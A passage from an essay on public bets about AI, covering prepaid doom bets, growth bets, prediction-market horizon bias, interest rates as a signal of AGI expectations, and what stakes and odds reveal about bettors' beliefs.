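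In the discussion below the essay, the philosopher Richard Chappell replied that an election forecaster may still have done a good job when a candidate given a 40% chance wins. He wanted more public bets on AI, but he doubted that losing one should prompt soul-searching, because a single result can't easily resolve deep disagreements about which starting assumptions are reasonable. He also thought the practical question was whether imminent AGI was likely enough to justify precautions, and a crash would not show that it had been too unlikely to justify them.

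Bouchard answered that a crash should make people re-examine their reasoning, even if it doesn't settle anything. Bouchard accepted that an election forecaster can reasonably defend a 40% forecast, since anyone can examine the polls and the model behind it. Many forecasts of AGI rest on intuition, and there are few chances to test them. If forecasters can also explain away a missed date by saying they never gave it a 100% chance, they lose one of those few tests.

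Bouchard's numbers give some support to Chappell. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within a decade below 0.05% and thought that most effective altruists put it at 50% or more. If the decade passed without AGI, the evidence would favor Bouchard's estimate over the 50% estimate by only 2 to 1, and an observer who had been evenly divided would still give the 50% estimate a 33% chance of being right. If AGI arrived, the evidence would favor the 50% estimate by at least 1,000 to 1. A crash in share prices would be a less direct test than AGI failing to arrive by a predicted date because, as another commenter noted, the internet kept growing after many of its early companies failed.

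But Bouchard is right that people can expose some errors without anyone losing a bet. Much of the essay consists of complaints about invented graphs and forecasts that rest on guesses, and readers can check those complaints now. If they are correct, they would remain correct even if AGI arrived next year.

Sceptics should also say what would change their minds. A commenter who works as a forecaster asked Bouchard about the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best AI then scored 18%, and the commenter asked whether a score of 80% by June 2027 would make real machine creativity by 2033 seem more likely. Bouchard doubted that the test meant more than earlier ones, and would have been more impressed by an AI that behaved like a curious toddler or a cat. The commenter worried, fairly, that the same reasoning could dismiss almost any evidence short of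 real machine creativity itself.

Chappell and Bouchard were partly arguing about different kinds of failure. A result can refute a claim, discredit a forecaster or settle a dispute, and each requires stronger conditions than the one before. Growth of 15% by 2033 would refute the claim that it would not happen. It would seriously discredit someone who had given it a 0.1% chance, but not someone who had given it a 15% chance, unless that person had a long record of similar misses. It would settle a dispute only if the two sides had agreed beforehand that their disagreement depended on growth, and most people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone have not agreed to that.

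How much the loser should change their mind should depend on how badly the result fits their forecast. If MacAskill gave 15% growth a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, he should become slightly less confident in the assumptions behind that forecast. If Moll gave it a 2% chance and it does happen, he would have much more to explain, including why he thought the economy was so unlikely to change that fast.

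## How can a bet pay out if money loses its value or nobody survives?

In an ordinary bet on human extinction, the pessimist cannot profit from being right because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in 2017 with a prepaid doom bet, in which the optimist pays the pessimist at the start and the pessimist repays a larger sum if people are still alive at the end.

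Caplan (2017) published the bet's terms, which Yudkowsky had written. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for US inflation, unless uncontrolled AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that follows orders, though he probably couldn't collect. Yudkowsky said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he half-jokingly hoped to use Caplan's luck to help humanity.

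*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger bet, made in 2024. Colbourn thought that AGI was at most five years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%, while Vasco Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024.

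### A loan that lapses at the end of the world

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Financially, the bet is very similar to a loan. Caplan lent $100 for 13 years and should get back twice as much after inflation, a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Grilo's money doubles in 3.67 years, or about 21% a year. Caplan called his bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky.

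Suppose that the pessimist receives an amount *X*, repays *kX* after *T* years if the world survives, and gives doom by then a probability *p*. Suppose also that, leaving doom aside, he would accept a real return of *r* a year for waiting for his money. He gains when

(1 − *p*) × *k* < (1 + *r*)^*T*.

The left side is what the pessimist expects to repay for each dollar he receives, and the right side is what having that dollar early is worth to him. *k* is 2 in both bets. The table shows how likely he must think doom is for him to gain from each bet.

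| Real value of having money a year sooner | Caplan–Yudkowsky (13 years) | Grilo–Colbourn (3.67 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | any probability | 29% |

Colbourn said that he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. If that rate measures how much he values having money sooner, the bet is worth taking for him only if he thinks doom by the end of 2027 is more than about 29% likely. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because the 10% already includes inflation, while his doubled repayment is also increased to match inflation. With inflation at 2.5% a year, the threshold would be about 35%. He told other commenters that he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay, which is above both thresholds.

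But an ordinary loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies. Someone choosing between the bet and a loan should therefore multiply the cost of each by 1 − *p*, so the probability of doom cancels out. The bet is cheaper only if *k* < (1 + *r*)^*T*, where *r* is now the loan's interest rate. For Colbourn, borrowing €10,000 at 10% would cost about €14,200 after 3.67 years, or about €16,700 if the rate rose to 15%. The bet costs him €20,000 plus inflation. The crypto loan would therefore have been cheaper however sure he was of doom.

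The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection and suggested that Colbourn should have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get crypto loans, but their rates could rise and he might lose the collateral. He also wanted public attention, which a loan would not bring. Grilo thought a pessimist should take the cheapest loans first and turn to bets only once further borrowing would cost as much. On that reasoning, accepting a prepaid doom bet at 21% shows that someone has run out of cheaper credit or wants something from the bet besides money, but it is much weaker evidence about the probability of doom.

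The optimist's side of the bet is no easier to interpret. Grilo kept his savings in a fund that tracks world share prices, and assumed it would return 5% a year after inflation. Over 3.67 years, that would turn €1 into €1.20. The bet promised him €2 for each €1, so he needed only a 60% chance of being repaid in full to match the fund's expected return. Given his views on extinction, nearly all of his risk was that Colbourn would not pay.

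### Trusting a borrower who expects the end

The pessimist also has to spend the money to benefit from receiving it early. If he banks it until the deadline and the world ends, he has gained nothing. Spending it makes repayment less certain, so the optimist will want security, and providing that security can wipe out the pessimist's gain. One commenter, summarising an argument Yudkowsky made elsewhere, said that Colbourn would do better to donate *X* directly than to lock up 2*X* to receive *X*. If Colbourn has 2*X* to lock up, he could give half of it to PauseAI and keep the rest.

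Colbourn answered that he was already keeping about half of his money for the long term, because he saw about a 50% chance that humanity would survive, so he wasn't giving up anything he had planned to spend. He also expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double if people survived, which would cover the repayment. That answer works for someone who puts the chance of doom at 50%, but it makes the bet partly a wager on his investments. If he put the chance at 95%, he would have little reason to keep savings for 2028, and anyone who had lent to him could reasonably worry about repayment.

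Another commenter thought that such a person might reasonably refuse to keep the money for repayment at all. If an extra €20,000 could help to prevent extinction, a damaged reputation in the unlikely event of survival would be a small price. Colbourn found this attitude repugnant and said that he valued his reputation more than the sums involved. He had also offered to bet up to $250,000, and strangers couldn't be expected to rely on his word for that much. He considered several forms of security:

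- **His house.** Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court would probably not enforce the contract.
- **Escrow.** A third party would hold the money until the deadline, but both sides would have to trust that party, and Colbourn could not use the money in the meantime.
- **A crypto contract.** Software would release the payment automatically, but he would have to lock up far more than he owed in case the price of his coins collapsed.

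It helped Grilo that the money went to an organisation. The payment felt like the donations he already made each year, and Colbourn's altruistic motive made Grilo more confident of being repaid.

The same worry applies, less strongly, to Yudkowsky's $200. One of Caplan's readers suggested that a bettor who becomes more certain of doom is more likely to default, because he is less likely to save for repayment. Another thought the outcome would depend mainly on whether both men, or their estates, remembered to settle in 2030.

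*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Colbourn has since accepted Yudkowsky's terms too. Caplan paid him $250 and will receive $500 plus inflation if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. He notes that this doubles his money in less than four years, a return of roughly 20% a year, instead of the almost 13 years in his bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan adds that doomers would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years if they took their own view seriously, but that he has never met one who was doing so.

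The absence of reckless borrowing is decent evidence that people are not nearly certain of doom within a few years, but weak evidence about the beliefs of the much larger group who consider doom a serious possibility. Someone who gives doom by 2030 a 20% chance has an 80% chance of living with the debts, and would lose heavily by borrowing at 20% a year. Even someone at 60% might prefer not to risk bankruptcy, and few banks will lend large unsecured sums to a person who plans to spend them on holidays.

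A reader of the 2017 post described another way to arrange the payments. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would pay him $1,000 plus inflation if somebody created superintelligent AI that did not share human values and the world survived. The optimist pays first here too, but the payout condition fits the dispute about AI risk much better than a fixed date does. If people are still alive in 2030 because nobody has built such an AI yet, Caplan collects anyway, but the reader would not collect yet.

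### What a dollar is worth in a boom

A growth bet doesn't need prepayment, because MacAskill could collect in a boom, though the money might matter less to him by then. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, where every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. An extra dollar is then worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

Suppose that a bettor believes there is a probability *p* of explosive growth and that such growth would multiply their wealth by *m*. For a stake that is small compared with their wealth, the implied probability *q* at which they break even satisfies

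*q* / (1 − *q*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × 1 / *m*.

If *p* is 20% and *m* is 2, the right side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so *q* is about 11%. Someone who believed the chance was 20% would refuse to bet at any implied probability above 11%. The last column of the table reverses the calculation to show how likely a bettor must think the boom is before accepting the odds in the August bet.

| Bettor's wealth in the boom | Break-even price for a 20% belief | Belief needed to accept 1:4 odds |
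|---|---|---|
| Halves | 33% | 11% |
| Unchanged | 20% | 20% |
| Rises by 15% | 18% | 22% |
| Doubles | 11% | 33% |
| Rises fourfold | 6% | 50% |

Growth of 15% would make the average American only 15% richer, which changes the odds very little. But such a boom might last several years, and people who own shares in AI companies could gain far more than the average. Many of those who expect powerful AI own such shares. According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, a common answer to why believers don't bet is that they already have, by buying Nvidia. Someone whose savings are mostly in AI shares might even take Moll's side as insurance, while thinking a boom quite likely.

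The first row describes the opposite case. A writer who expected AI to take over their work would be poorer in the boom and would value the winnings more, so they might back explosive growth at 1:4 odds even if they thought it had only a 12% chance.

The same reasoning applies to the other side of the bet. If Moll's wealth would also double in a boom, losing $40,000 would hurt him less then, and he could accept the agreed odds even if he thought the chance of a boom was 30%. Two people who both thought the chance was 20%, and who would be twice as rich in a boom, would agree on a price of about 11%. An observer who took that price as their forecast would underestimate the chance they gave a boom by almost half.

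Extinction also distorts the odds of a growth bet. If everyone died in 2031 before any boom, neither side would pay, so the terms should depend only on the futures in which somebody can collect. Suppose a person assigns a 40% chance to extinction without a boom, 15% to explosive growth, and 45% to an ordinary economy. Among the futures in which the bet pays out, explosive growth has a probability of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. That person should take MacAskill's side at odds that imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, despite thinking the chance is only 15%.

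*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* deals with some of these problems by tying all payments to US consumer prices from August 2026 until the bet settles. Without that clause, inflation of 3% a year would remove about a fifth of the payments' purchasing power by the end of 2033. Indexing keeps what the winnings can buy roughly constant, but those goods would still matter less to someone who already has plenty. If AI made consumer prices fall during the boom, Moll and Ho would have to pay fewer dollars.

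Moll's $40,000 would go to a charity that works on AI safety, AI governance or existential risk, while the other bettors would receive cash. MacAskill's own wealth therefore matters less than what the charity could do with the money. It might do very little if explosive growth had already made other donors rich, or if the important decisions about AI had already been made. But the bet settles as soon as the official figures show the boom, which might be when such a charity had most to do. Colbourn also had to consider timing, and he was sure that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028.

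The August bettors put nothing in escrow and rely on their reputations. Each can keep investing the stake until somebody has to pay, so the bet costs almost nothing in the meantime. In return they accept counterparty risk, mostly from Ho, who would owe $200,000 to two people. That risk is probably smaller than in a doom bet, because losing would not mean that Ho had been planning for a world without a future, and he would owe the money in a year when the economy had grown by 15%.

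### The cost of waiting

Prediction markets solve the problem of trust by collecting the money in advance, but traders then have to wait until the market settles to be paid. A "yes" contract and a "no" contract together cost $1. As with Hanson's rain coupons, exactly one of them pays out, and its holder receives the full dollar.

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within two years and "yes" costs 4 cents. A trader who wants to correct the price has to buy "no" for 96 cents, which will be worth 99 cents on average. That is a gain of about 3% over two years, and a savings account at 4% a year would pay more than twice as much, so the trader has no reason to buy and the price stays at 4 cents. Buyers of "yes" tie up only 4 cents each, so they lose much less interest while they wait. Prices of unlikely events therefore tend to be too high, and by more when the deadline is further away.

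Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. "No" traded at around 96 cents for months. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that a buyer at that price would earn about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, so the price is compatible with near-certainty that he would not return. They model a price as

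price = probability × discount for waiting,

and estimate the discount from Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never suffered a large reversal. Correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency for nearly certain outcomes to look less certain when settlement was further away. The discount may be overestimated, because some of those contracts probably carried a little real doubt.

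The effect would be large for a market with the same deadline as the August bet. If traders could safely earn 3% a year elsewhere, a dollar certain to arrive in 7.4 years would be worth about 80 cents today. Nobody would have a financial reason to pay more than 80 cents for "no", so a few enthusiasts could keep "yes" at 20 cents even if every other trader thought explosive growth impossible. The page would show the same 20% that MacAskill and Moll agreed on, but a visitor could learn almost nothing from it about how likely explosive growth was.

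Researchers disagree about how large this bias is in practice. Page and Clemen analyzed more than 500,000 trades on the Intrade exchange and found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points attributable to long horizons, according to the economist Caleb Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). The cause is hard to isolate in real markets because people also know less about distant events. Maresca therefore had AI language models trade in simulated markets that lasted either four days or two years, with the same information in both. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of error. It had a much greater effect on how much the models traded, with 75% of their wealth going into the four-day markets and 17% into the two-year ones.

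When Maresca paid the simulated traders interest on their positions, the share of their wealth that they put into the two-year markets rose to 62%, and about 83% of the loss of accuracy disappeared. The traders were language models, which may be more patient and consistent than human gamblers, so the direction of the effects is more convincing than the small size of the bias. Even so, a bias of 0.72 percentage points matters for forecasts of very unlikely events. It nearly doubles the apparent chance of an event with a true probability of 1%, though it is trivial for an event with a 40% chance.

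The exchanges have adopted the same remedy. Kalshi, the other large prediction market, began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, at 4.05% a year. It now lists a rate of 3.50% for American customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only in certain markets, and says its aim is to keep long-term prices accurate. Both companies can change their rates at any time, so traders cannot rely on the current rate for a contract that lasts until 2033. The rates are also roughly those of a savings account, so they do not fully compensate a trader who would otherwise have bought shares.

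Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* compares the prices of one sports contract on two markets. The Seattle Seahawks' chance of winning the next Super Bowl was priced at 8.5% on Kalshi, which paid interest on the position, and 10.5% on Polymarket, which did not. If Kalshi's price was right, buying "no" on Polymarket would have returned about 2.2% on average over nine months, less than the money could have earned in US government debt. A single contract proves little, and Quantcha sells tools to traders, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts.

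### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Waiting costs depend on interest rates, and interest rates might themselves show how seriously investors take explosive growth or extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either expectation should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest version of the model,

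real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × expected growth,

where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer (it is 1 with logarithmic utility). With impatience of 1% a year, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is about 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, the level at which Chow and colleagues define AI as transformative, it would be about 31%.

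Smaller probabilities would also affect interest rates. An investor who thought there was a 20% chance that money would be worthless in ten years, because everyone was dead or already had all they wanted, would require a promised repayment 1.25 times as large (1/0.8). That adds about 2.3 percentage points a year to the interest rate on a ten-year loan.

This test has advantages over a prepaid doom bet. The bond market is enormous, and governments are safer borrowers than Colbourn. A pessimist who expects real rates to rise can also bet against long-term bonds and profit once other investors become worried, before any catastrophe happens. Share prices are a poorer guide, as Chow and colleagues explain, because rapid growth could raise profits, but extinction would end them, and higher interest rates would make distant profits less valuable today.

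Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real interest rates. In the January 2023 forum post that grew into the paper, they observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it, so a sceptic and a believer could accept the same evidence and still disagree.

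Later critics questioned whether interest rates had to rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Trammell's string quartet example shows why this could matter. If growth brings more of the same food, an extra dollar in the future buys something people already have plenty of. But people might be eager to save if growth brings new goods they want to afford, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years.

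Maresca reached a similar conclusion using a model with different kinds of investor. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI capable of most human work raises growth in the model from 2% to 11%, while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Average growth is a poor guide to rates if the gains go mainly to people who own shares. Workers who fear for their wages may save more and prefer government bonds for their safety, which pushes down bond returns.

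The best current evidence also points to lower yields. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. To check that this was not chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with randomly chosen dates, dropped up to three releases at a time, and controlled for other economic news.

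On the simple theory, good news about AI progress should have raised yields. If that theory is right, the average release made investors lower their estimate of either annual consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, by about 0.1 points. The first explanation looks doubtful, because thirty permanent reductions of that size would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth that Americans are used to. But professional forecasters raised their median forecast for productivity growth over ten years from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026).

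Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save a lot and want safe assets, or to shareholders while the typical buyer of bonds becomes poorer. A third explanation is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Kung, Paron and a co-author develop this explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The pattern may also depend on the kind of model. Andrews and Farboodi report that in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to the original study, yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run.

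Investors therefore seem to regard new AI models as important news for the whole economy, but their bond purchases do not show what they expect to happen. Econbrowser reports that the real rate implied by professional forecasts has risen from about 1.0% to 1.7%. If fear that money will become worthless explained the entire increase, it would correspond to about a 7% chance of that happening within ten years. But the higher productivity forecasts could explain most of the increase without anything extraordinary happening.

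Even a steep rise in real interest rates would not settle the disagreement between Barnett and Yudkowsky. On the simple theory, rates would be high whether investors agreed with Barnett that AI would bring an enormous boom or with Yudkowsky that it would kill everyone.

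## Do larger or more even stakes make a bet more credible?

Andrew Ho staked $200,000 on the August bet and MacAskill staked $10,000, but Ho isn't necessarily twenty times as sure of his view. The dollars at stake, the share of the bettor's wealth, and the odds are different things, though people often treat them as a single measure of confidence. The odds determine how likely the bettor has to think the event is, while the share of wealth determines how much a mistake would hurt. We can learn little from the dollar figure alone, because $10,000 may be years of savings for one person and a minor expense for another.

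Moll and Ho together risk four times as much as their opponents because the agreed odds imply an 80% chance that their side will win. If all five bettors multiplied their stakes by ten, the odds would stay the same.

A stake does reveal something extra when it is a large part of what the bettor owns. Suppose that someone with logarithmic utility risks a share *f* of their wealth to win *b* times that amount. They should accept only if

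*p* × ln(1 + *b* × *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*) > 0,

where *p* is the probability of winning and ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the lowest *p* at which they should accept.

| Share of wealth at risk | Belief needed at even odds | Belief needed at 1:4 odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 53% | 24% |
| 25% | 56% | 29% |
| 50% | 63% | 39% |
| 90% | 78% | 60% |

Someone who risks half of their wealth at 1:4 odds must therefore put the chance of winning at 39% or more, almost twice the break-even probability for a small stake. But spectators seldom know how rich a bettor is. In the comments on an Econlib (2016) post, one reader told Caplan that his wagers were a pittance compared with his salary, and doubted that his outstanding bets totaled more than $1,000. Tabarrok once proposed tying the stake to income. In a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should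 Run a Betting Market*, he suggested that the newspaper hold back part of Nate Silver's salary and bet it at the odds implied by Silver's model.

### Even odds on an unlikely event

Even odds are a poor test of belief in an unlikely event. Someone who sees a 40% chance of 15% growth by 2033 strongly disagrees with someone who sees a 2% chance. But the first person should still refuse to bet on it at even odds, because they would lose 20 cents per dollar bet on average. Only people who think the event is more likely than not have a reason to accept, so deBoer's offer could not test Alexander's view.

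Silver's own offer in 2012 had a similar weakness. The television host Joe Scarborough had called him a joke for giving Obama a 73.6% chance in what Scarborough considered a 50-50 race, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. Silver offered to bet him $1,000. Leaving aside that the money would go to the Red Cross, Silver would expect to gain about $470 by his own forecast. Someone who thought the race was even would expect to gain nothing, so Scarborough could have refused without doubting his own view. If Silver had risked $1,600 against $1,000, the bet would have broken even at about 62%, and each man would have expected a profit of roughly $300 by his own estimate.

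Uneven stakes also have a drawback: the less likely the event, the less a sceptic can win relative to the amount risked. At a price of 1%, a sceptic has to risk $9,900 to win the believer's $100. A sceptic who thinks the true chance is 0.1% would expect to make about $90, which is hardly worth the trouble if the money arrives in 2033 and the opponent might not pay.

### Do small payments make people more honest?

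Political scientists have tested whether small payments change what people claim to believe. Democrats and Republicans in the United States often give different answers to factual questions about the economy, depending on which party is in power. They might believe their answers, or they might just be showing support for their party.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments to test whether rewarding correct answers narrows the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. In the first, 419 Democrats and Republicans took an online survey in October 2008. For a randomly chosen group, each correct answer earned an entry, worth about 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The average difference between the two parties' answers was 11.8% of the range of possible answers without the prize and 5.3% with it, a reduction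 of 55%.

The second experiment, in 2012, paid between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer and reduced the gap by 60%. Another group could also earn between a fifth and a third of that amount by choosing "don't know". They did so 48% of the time, and the gap was about 80% smaller than among people who were not paid for accuracy. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) took the research as evidence that partisans do not really believe what they say. The "don't know" answers suggest that many of them had no firm belief.

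Larger payments did not clearly work better. Ten cents removed about 56% of the gap and a dollar removed about 80%, but 75 cents seemed to reduce it less than ten cents did. The groups were too small to establish a pattern.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found that money might not be necessary to reduce partisan bias in survey answers. They surveyed representative samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008 and paid some of them $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's own party minus the percentage that erred against it. Payment reduced bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. In the 2008 survey, another group received no money, only a message that accurate answers were important to the research. Bias in that survey was 9.9 points without encouragement, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message.

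Prior and colleagues suggest that some people who gave biased answers without any encouragement may have guessed in their party's favour because a less biased guess would have taken more effort, so they were not necessarily hiding what they knew.

Later results were less encouraging. Peterson and colleagues asked people to choose a news article and then judge whether political statements were true, and offered some of them money for correct answers. The payments only slightly narrowed the gap between the parties' answers, according to PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020). The payments had no effect on the equally obvious partisan divide in which articles people chose.

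Money also made no visible difference to the accuracy of forecasts for American football games. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared prices before 208 games on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong, the average error was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. They suggested that two effects might have cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but it also gives rich traders more influence, whether or not they forecast well, while people on a play-money exchange can only become rich by making good predictions.

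The study began as a wager. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls that he was running NewsFutures when he bet Wolfers a bottle of wine that real money would not produce better predictions. He won the bet. He also reports that a later play-money market of his was 16–17% more accurate than two real-money rivals on four political contests in 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote. Four contests is a very small sample, and he still runs that market.

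These results apply only partly to bets on AI. The survey questions had answers that some people already knew, and the researchers could pay for correct answers almost immediately. A stake on economic growth in 2032 may discourage exaggeration, but it can't draw out an answer that nobody has yet. The football traders learned results every week, so good forecasters had time to gain influence, but the August bettors may wait until 2034 for a single result.

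Very small payments can sometimes change what people say, and this is the experimental finding most likely to apply to bets. If it does, Karnofsky's $1,000 stake may have made him choose his words nearly as carefully as $10,000 would have. Offering to pay people who admitted they didn't know worked best in the experiments, but an ordinary bet pays them nothing.

### Bets that hide what people believe

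Someone can stake money sincerely and still reveal nothing about their forecast. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives an example of his own in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). The economist Brad DeLong gave him 50-to-1 odds that US inflation would not exceed 5% before the end of July 2015. That bet alone might suggest that Smith saw at least a 2% chance of high inflation. But he had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, giving him only 25-to-1 odds. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 pizza dinners and lose 25. If it did not, he would win one and lose one, so he could take both bets whatever he thought about inflation.

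The hedge may have been less perfect than Smith thought. DeLong's published terms, in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!* (2014), also required unemployment to have averaged at least 6% over the same year. Smith mentions no such condition in his bet with Chovanec. If there was none, Smith could have lost 25 dinners to Chovanec and won nothing from DeLong if inflation had been high in a booming economy.

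Smith argues more broadly that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns or cares about. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* cites Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. He would be too proud of his work on them to mind losing if they existed, and winning would be some comfort for the wasted years if they did not. People also bet for fun, out of vanity, or to strike a pose, and Smith admits that he made one of his bets partly as an excuse to go out for pizza. He agrees with Cowen that people reveal their beliefs through their whole portfolio of investments, and mostly reveal their personality through bets.

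Caplan replies in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* (Bet On It) that real people do not think like this. Even Nobel Prize-winning economists invest by simple rules of thumb and rarely change their holdings. Cowen himself changes his mind "a hundred times a day", Caplan writes, but has followed the same investment strategy for years, so nobody could work out his opinions from it. People deal with one question at a time, so the best way to find out what someone thinks about inflation is to press them to bet on it.

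Dourado observes in *Some points on betting* that everyone in the dispute agrees that clever hedging is possible and that much of what a person has at stake, such as a career or reputation, cannot be traded.

Caplan is probably right about most people who make small bets. But he concedes that portfolio theory works fairly well for sophisticated investors, and several people who have bet on AI are economists or investors, or have careers that depend on how AI turns out. His argument also doesn't cover people who bet for publicity.

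### Paying for attention

Balaji Srinivasan lost far more money than any of the AI bettors have staked, but his bet is very weak evidence of what he expected. In March 2023 James Medlock, a pseudonymous Twitter user, joked that he would bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, accepted. The Daily Mile's *Crypto Investor Balaji Srinivasan Loses $1 Million Bitcoin Bet* quotes his terms. Medlock would buy one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, and Srinivasan would put up $1 million for 90 days. He was betting that the dollar would collapse and bitcoin would reach $1 million.

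Srinivasan conceded in early May, well before the deadline. He paid $500,000 to Medlock and split another $1 million between the charity GiveDirectly and Chaincode Labs, a bitcoin research centre, according to The Block's *Balaji loses $1 million bitcoin bet as U.S. dollar fails to collapse*. Quartz's *Balaji Srinivasan lost $1 million* attributes the GiveDirectly donation to Medlock but gives the same total of $1.5 million. Srinivasan said he spent the money to send "a provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy.

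The bet made no financial sense even for someone certain of winning. With $1 million, Srinivasan could have bought about 38 bitcoins. If bitcoin had then reached $1 million, those would have been worth $38 million, while the bet would have won him only one. If he was wrong, he would have kept whatever the 38 bitcoins were worth. Buying them was better at any probability of hyperinflation, so nobody can infer his probability from the bet. The $1 million stake is good evidence that he badly wanted people to worry about the dollar.

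Colbourn's prepaid doom bet had a similar purpose. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he said his main motive was to show how serious he was. He thought a smaller sum would not have the same impact, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet. He would also have preferred an opponent hostile to worries about AI, because a bet against someone broadly on his own side made a weaker statement.

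One critic there thought it slightly bad to present a bet as an honest estimate while expecting to lose money on it and hoping to recover the loss in publicity. The critic called Srinivasan's bet an even worse example. Another agreed that such signalling makes it harder to tell from bets what people actually believe. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, but others thought the long discussion was evidence that he had got what he wanted.

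To illustrate the critics' objection, suppose that someone risks $10,000 at even odds and values the publicity at $4,000. The bet is worth taking if they think their chance of winning is above 30%, although the odds seem to show a belief above 50%. A larger stake may make this problem worse, because it attracts more attention.

### A price between two beliefs

Even without publicity, the odds depend on how two people bargain. In May 2025 Vasco Grilo, who had bet against Colbourn, made a bet with David Manheim, a "superforecaster" at the forecasting company Good Judgment. Under the terms in Grilo (2025), *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation Manheim chooses if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to one Grilo chooses. These stakes imply a one-in-three probability of unemployment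 that high.

Manheim called these odds "pretty close to fair" by his own estimate and said he mainly wanted to put his unusually pessimistic views on the record. Grilo did not give his own probability, but he mostly regards AI as a normal technology. Suppose Manheim thought the chance was 36% and Grilo thought it was 5%. The table shows the average gain each could expect if Manheim always risked $1,000.

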